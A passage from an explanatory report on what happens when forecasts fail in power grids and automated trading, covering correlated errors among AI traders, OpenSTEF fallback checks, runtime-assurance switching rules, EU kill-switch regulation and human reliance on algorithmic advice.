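These episodes are evidence for limiting shared exposure, since similar funds again lost money at the same time. They are weaker evidence for selling gradually, because there is no public record of how quickly each fund cut its positions.

### Traders that share an AI model

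The AI selloff of 2026 was a fall in the shares of AI companies, and it isn't evidence that AI traders caused the losses. Regulators do worry that AI traders could cause such losses. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that AI-driven traders could take similar positions and react alike under stress, especially if many firms rely on the same few models.

Sharing software is not new in this business. Khandani and Lo noted in 2007 that many funds used the same commercial risk models, which pushed them towards the same positions. A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If n traders' forecast errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and each pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

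√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 traders' forecast errors are equally variable and uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average error is 0.10 times that of a single trader's error, because most errors cancel out. If each pair of traders' errors has a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 0.55, so the group's combined error is typically more than five times as large.

The experimental evidence is more reassuring about herding in which traders copy each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic trading experiment with language models in place of people. The models followed the crowd less than people do and relied more on private information, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. But real funds using the same model may also give it the same public data, so they could make the same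 trade without copying anyone.

AEMO had a similar problem in August 2025, when 34 wind and solar units with separate approvals turned out to depend on one company's software. A lender could ask funds which forecasting models they use and set a combined limit for those that share one. This would miss models that have different names but were trained on the same data, so the lender should also check whether the funds tend to lose money on the same days.

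## What should take over from a failed forecast, and when should the forecast return?

A fund that stops trusting its forecast still has positions to manage, and a grid operator still has to schedule power stations for the next five minutes. Both need a fallback prepared before the forecast fails. The table lists the usual fallbacks, from the closest substitute for the forecast to the most drastic measure.

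| Fallback | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Last valid forecast | A stored forecast that still covers the coming hours | Conditions have changed since, or the fault had already begun |
| Recent or seasonal value, such as demand at this hour last week | Accurate past readings | Holidays, sudden changes in the weather, lockdowns |
| Simple statistical model | A few reliable inputs and regular testing | Faults or shifts that affect both models |
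| Cautious fixed rule, such as extra reserve or a smaller position | Spare capacity or capital | Long failures, because the cost builds up |
| Person | Time, information and authority to act | Decisions due within minutes, or too many at once |
| Shutdown | A state in which it is safe to stop | A live grid, or a trader with open positions |

The best substitute depends on the fault. Last week's demand works well when the weather feed fails, but it is useless if the meters were already faulty last week.

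A fallback usually has larger errors than the forecast it replaces, so the decision rule has to change as well. In the blending example, the fallback's errors had a standard deviation of 1,500 MW. An operator who relies on it alone needs about 3,490 MW of reserve to keep the chance of a shortage at 1%. With the usual 1,163 MW, the chance rises to 22%.

### Fallbacks in OpenSTEF

OpenSTEF is an open-source system for forecasting electricity demand and renewable output. Its guide *Reliability and Fallback* describes two data checks and two fallback models. A second guide, *Reliability and Fallback Strategies*, adds a limit on the model's age and a forecast that repeats last week's values.

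| Problem | Default limit | Suggested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stuck at one value | 24 hours | Zero for every hour, or the historical median |
| Missing data | Less than 50% present | The same range of values for every hour, based on whatever history exists |
| Model too old, and retraining has failed | 7 days | Last week's values, or those from two weeks ago |
| Model performing badly | Set by the user | Last valid forecast, while the model retrains |

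Each failed check produces a named error, such as "FlatlinerDetectedError" for a stuck reading. The user's own program has to catch the error and start the fallback, because OpenSTEF doesn't change models by itself. A company that installs the checks but never writes that code gets no forecast when a check fails.

The default settings work for a dead meter but are a poor defence against short faults. A reading has to be stuck for 24 hours before the check flags it, and the check looks only for readings stuck at zero unless the user changes a setting. A one-hour limit would catch faults sooner but would also raise false alarms at factories that run steadily.

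Falling back to zero can be dangerous. If a meter sticks at a substation that is still supplying 40 MW, the forecast and all its quantiles become zero. An operator who sizes reserve from those quantiles would hold none, just when the true load is least certain. The historical median is a safer centre for the forecast, but the interval around it should also be wide when a meter is stuck.

OpenSTEF labels every fallback forecast as a fallback, which AEMO's system for self-forecasts had no way to do. The label helps only if the receiving program uses it. Fallback forecasts have the same format as ordinary ones, so a decision rule that doesn't check the label will run normally and keep its usual reserve.

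### Taking over before it is too late

Engineers who build aircraft and robots have a stricter design for fallbacks, called runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex controller does the work and a simple, verified controller stands by. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in words is

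action = complex controller's action, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's action

A state is safe only if the backup can still prevent an accident from there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already unsafe because no driver could stop it in time.

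At 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 44.7² / (2 × 8) = 125 metres to stop. The monitor also has to allow for the time until its next check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) requires the safe controller to take over immediately if running the complex controller for one more interval before switching could lead to a forbidden state. With a check every tenth of a second, the car travels another 4.5 metres between checks, so it must start braking about 130 metres from the wall.

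This design is attractive for neural networks and other models that nobody can fully verify. Engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the backup work, and they don't have to repeat the proof when someone retrains the main model. But the proof holds only if its model of the world is accurate. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the car needs 250 metres to stop, and the guarantee no longer applies. A frozen speedometer would also break the guarantee, because the monitor would be checking the wrong speed.

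The backup can also take over too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the complex controller can operate freely only within the certified safe region. For mobile robots, they address this by using several backup controllers and computing the safe region for the current situation as the robot runs.

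A grid fits this design fairly well. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that operators already work within explicit limits on power flows and voltage, and proposes a sequence of fallbacks from cautious dispatch through automatic protection to controlled power cuts. Start-up time is the grid's equivalent of stopping distance, so a power station that needs 12 hours' notice is a useful backup only if the operator calls on it at least 12 hours before the shortage.

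### Why a market has no fixed stopping distance

A trader's backup is usually to sell, and the cost of selling depends on what other traders are doing. Suppose a fund with leverage of 4:1 is willing to lose at most 15% of its capital. In a calm market, prices might move 1% against it before its next check, and selling might cost another 0.5%. At 4:1, these would cost 4% and 2% of capital, so the fund should start selling once it has lost 9%.

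If similar funds are also selling and both figures rise to 2%, getting out would cost 16% of capital. The fund would then be outside its safe region, even though it has not yet lost anything and its positions have not changed.

Nobody can prove an upper limit on the next price move the way engineers can measure a car's brakes. The losses of August 2007 suggest that a limit based on calm years would be far too optimistic. A fund can still use the Simplex idea by assuming a pessimistic exit cost and limiting its leverage accordingly, but the result is a judgement about risk rather than a proof.

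### When a 5% chance of failure is enough

An alarm seldom proves that a forecast has failed, so the system has to act on a probability, p. Let C be the extra cost of the fallback if the forecast is in fact fine, and G the amount that the fallback saves if the forecast has failed. Switching is worthwhile if p × G is more than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (C + G)

The table applies this to two earlier examples. In one, the solar farm may be sending false zeros while producing 80 MW, and the fallback is AEMO's own forecast. In the other, the standard deviation of the demand errors may have doubled, and the fallback is to double the reserve from 1,163 to 2,326 MW.

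| | Solar farm, average error | Reserve, hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, forecast is fine | 1.5 MW | 13,300 |
| Stay, forecast has failed | 80 MW | 72,100 |
| Switch, forecast is fine | 2 MW | 23,300 |
| Switch, forecast has failed | 2 MW | 26,700 |
| Average at p = 5%, stay | 5.4 MW | 16,200 |
| Average at p = 5%, switch | 2 MW | 23,500 |
| Probability at which switching pays | 0.6% | 18% |

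A 5% chance of failure easily justifies the switch for the solar farm, because the fallback is nearly as good as the forecast, but it doesn't justify doubling the reserve. The operator can do slightly better than either option by adding only about 120 MW, which lowers the average cost to about 16,000.

A better fallback therefore lets a system switch earlier. If the operator could get the same protection for an extra 2,000 an hour instead of 10,000, switching would be worthwhile at a probability of about 4%.

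The probability of a failure depends on how common failures are. Suppose the chance of a failure was one in 1,000 before the evidence came in. If the failure is of the kind the sceptic bet on, a betting test whose stake has reached 20 multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability to only about 2%. That is enough to switch in the first example but far too little in the second, so one alarm level can't suit every decision that uses the forecast.

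### Letting the forecast back in

Keeping a good forecast out of use can add more error than the failure did. Under AEMO's Tuesday rule, the solar farm could spend a week on the fallback, which adds 0.5 MW of error in each of 1,428 intervals, or 714 MW in total. Switching to the fallback ten minutes into a half-hour fault avoids about 310 MW of error. A large fault across many farms could still justify switching, but a quicker return to the original forecast would make the decision much easier.

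Returning to the main forecast too readily causes a different problem. Suppose the forecast's average absolute error is normally 400 MW, and every six hours an operator recalculates this error over the past day. The table compares a single threshold of 600 MW with a pair of thresholds, where the operator stops using the main forecast when its error rises above 600 MW and returns to it when the error falls below 450 MW.

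| Check | Average error | Single threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 MW | Main | Main |
| 2 | 620 MW | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | 590 MW | Main | Fallback |
| 4 | 610 MW | Fallback | Fallback |
| 5 | 570 MW | Main | Fallback |
| 6 | 630 MW | Fallback | Fallback |
| 7 | 560 MW | Main | Fallback |
| 8 | 480 MW | Main | Fallback |
| 9 | 440 MW | Main | Main |

The system switches six times with the single threshold and twice with the pair of thresholds. Each switch could mean starting a power station or paying to trade. With the single threshold, the system also returns to the forecast while its errors are still 40% above normal.

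The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the ordinary variation in the measure. If 24 independent errors average 400 MW, that average typically moves by about 60 MW by chance, so a gap of 150 MW is reasonable. If errors come in runs, the gap needs to be wider or the average needs to cover a longer period.

The operator can measure the main forecast's recent errors only if it keeps running, unused, beside the fallback. Twenty forecasts are too few to tell reliably whether it has recovered. Suppose a sound forecast misses its 90% interval 10% of the time and a failed one misses it 30% of the time. A rule that allows up to two misses in 20 would readmit a failed forecast about 4% of the time but keep out a sound one about 32% of the time. Allowing up to eight misses in 50 cuts these figures to about 2% and 6%. Collecting 50 forecasts takes about two days for a system that forecasts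 hourly and ten weeks for a trading system that forecasts once per trading day.

A forecast can also do well in a trial just because the difficult conditions have passed. PJM's demand models would probably have done well in any trial held in April, but that wouldn't have shown how they would perform in the next winter storm. An operator should therefore also replay the conditions in which the forecast failed. Some effects can't be tested without acting on the forecasts. A trader's forecasts don't move prices unless the trader uses them, and a home-buying company can't find out which owners would accept its offers unless it makes them.

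The last step is to restore the forecast gradually, for example by raising its trust weight to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1. If costs rise with the square of the error, a repeat failure at a weight of 0.25 does roughly a sixteenth of the damage it would do at full weight.

### Shut-off rules for automated traders

European law requires trading firms to have an emergency stop. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), calls it "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

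The kill rule does not specify what loss or error requires a firm to act, so each firm decides what counts as an emergency. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer about the rule from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. Firms that let clients trade directly through their systems must also be able to block or cancel certain client orders automatically.

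The main American rule, the Market Access Rule, acts earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2010, and it requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers' systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as duplicates and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The trigger is therefore a limit the broker chose in advance, but a forecast failure can cause large losses through orders that are all of normal size.

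Cancelling orders doesn't close positions. Suppose a fund plans to buy $100 million of shares and short $100 million of others, but stops when it has bought all of the first group and shorted only $40 million of the second. It is left with $60 million exposed to the market, and a 2% fall in all the shares would cost it $1.2 million. Cancelling every order also removes any the fund had placed to limit its losses. A firm therefore also needs a plan for the positions it still holds after the stop, and someone authorized to close them.

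### Do people decide better when they see the uncertainty?

The most relevant experiment is a game about trading wind power, which Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, report with 120 players. The players sold the output of an offshore wind farm that might shut down in very high winds. They could sell all of it or only half, with these results in euros:

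| Amount sold | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −5,000 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 2,500 |

Selling half is better if the chance of a shutdown is above one in three. Players first decided after seeing three single-number forecasts of power and one of wind speed. They then saw the range of 75 forecasts and could change their decisions.

*Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020) reports that players changed their decisions in 18% of cases, and that 91% of players changed at least one. They made more correct decisions and fewer risky ones, but their income was only slightly higher. The middle half of players' final scores fell within a 33% narrower range, which would be useful in a control room where several people work in shifts.

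This is weak evidence for a large benefit. All the players saw the single-number forecasts first, so they may have done better partly because they got a second look. The game was open to the public and did not record players' jobs. In one case the range looked narrow, and players wrongly took the risk. *Behavioural decision-making Experiments in weather-driven Energy Systems* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Giebel, 2022) describes a better design, in which each player makes 20 decisions with each kind of forecast, in random order.

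Evidence from outside energy is mixed. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a pre-registered experiment in which people made better decisions when given a short list of possible answers that should include the right one at a stated rate. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that it is unclear how best to use such a list, or whether it works better than other ways of showing uncertainty.

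People can also ignore a confidence signal. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 participants to forecast share prices 30 days ahead, first on their own and then again after seeing an algorithm's forecast. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm's average error was 4.9% and others that it was 18.4%. A forecast with a 4.9% error earned 151 points out of 200, while one with an 18.4% error earned only 16.

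When participants could adjust their answers freely and had not practised, they relied on the bad algorithm about as much as on the good one. Those with the bad algorithm would have done better to ignore it. Practice made people rely less on the algorithm whether it was good or bad, so it didn't teach them to tell the difference. The participants were only playing the role of financial advisers, and professional traders might do better.

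There is very little evidence about grid staff. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested software that recommends how to prepare for equipment failures, with only one pilot participant. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, tracked the eye movements of two people at AEMO workstations during training. Each workstation has seven main screens, and the operators had to piece together information from poorly connected programs. Investigating one alarm took two and a half minutes.

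### Handing control to a person at short notice

An AEMO dispatch interval lasts five minutes, so a person who has to notice an alarm, find its cause and choose a fallback will often be too late for the next decision. The fallback should therefore start automatically, and the person should then decide whether to keep it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an extreme case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or an instructor's radio calls, so warnings alone would not have saved the aircraft. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

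A person who takes over needs more than an interval or an error figure. In the wind game, the best decision changes when the chance of a shutdown crosses one in three, so it helps to compare that chance with this threshold. A control-room display could likewise show the probability that the forecast has failed next to the probability above which switching is the better choice, along with the fallback already in use.

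Staff also need practice at noticing bad advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in automated advice, with healthcare as its example. A grid operator could include false zeros in a training session. The session should also include genuine shutdowns, because someone who rejects every zero would pass a drill with only false ones.
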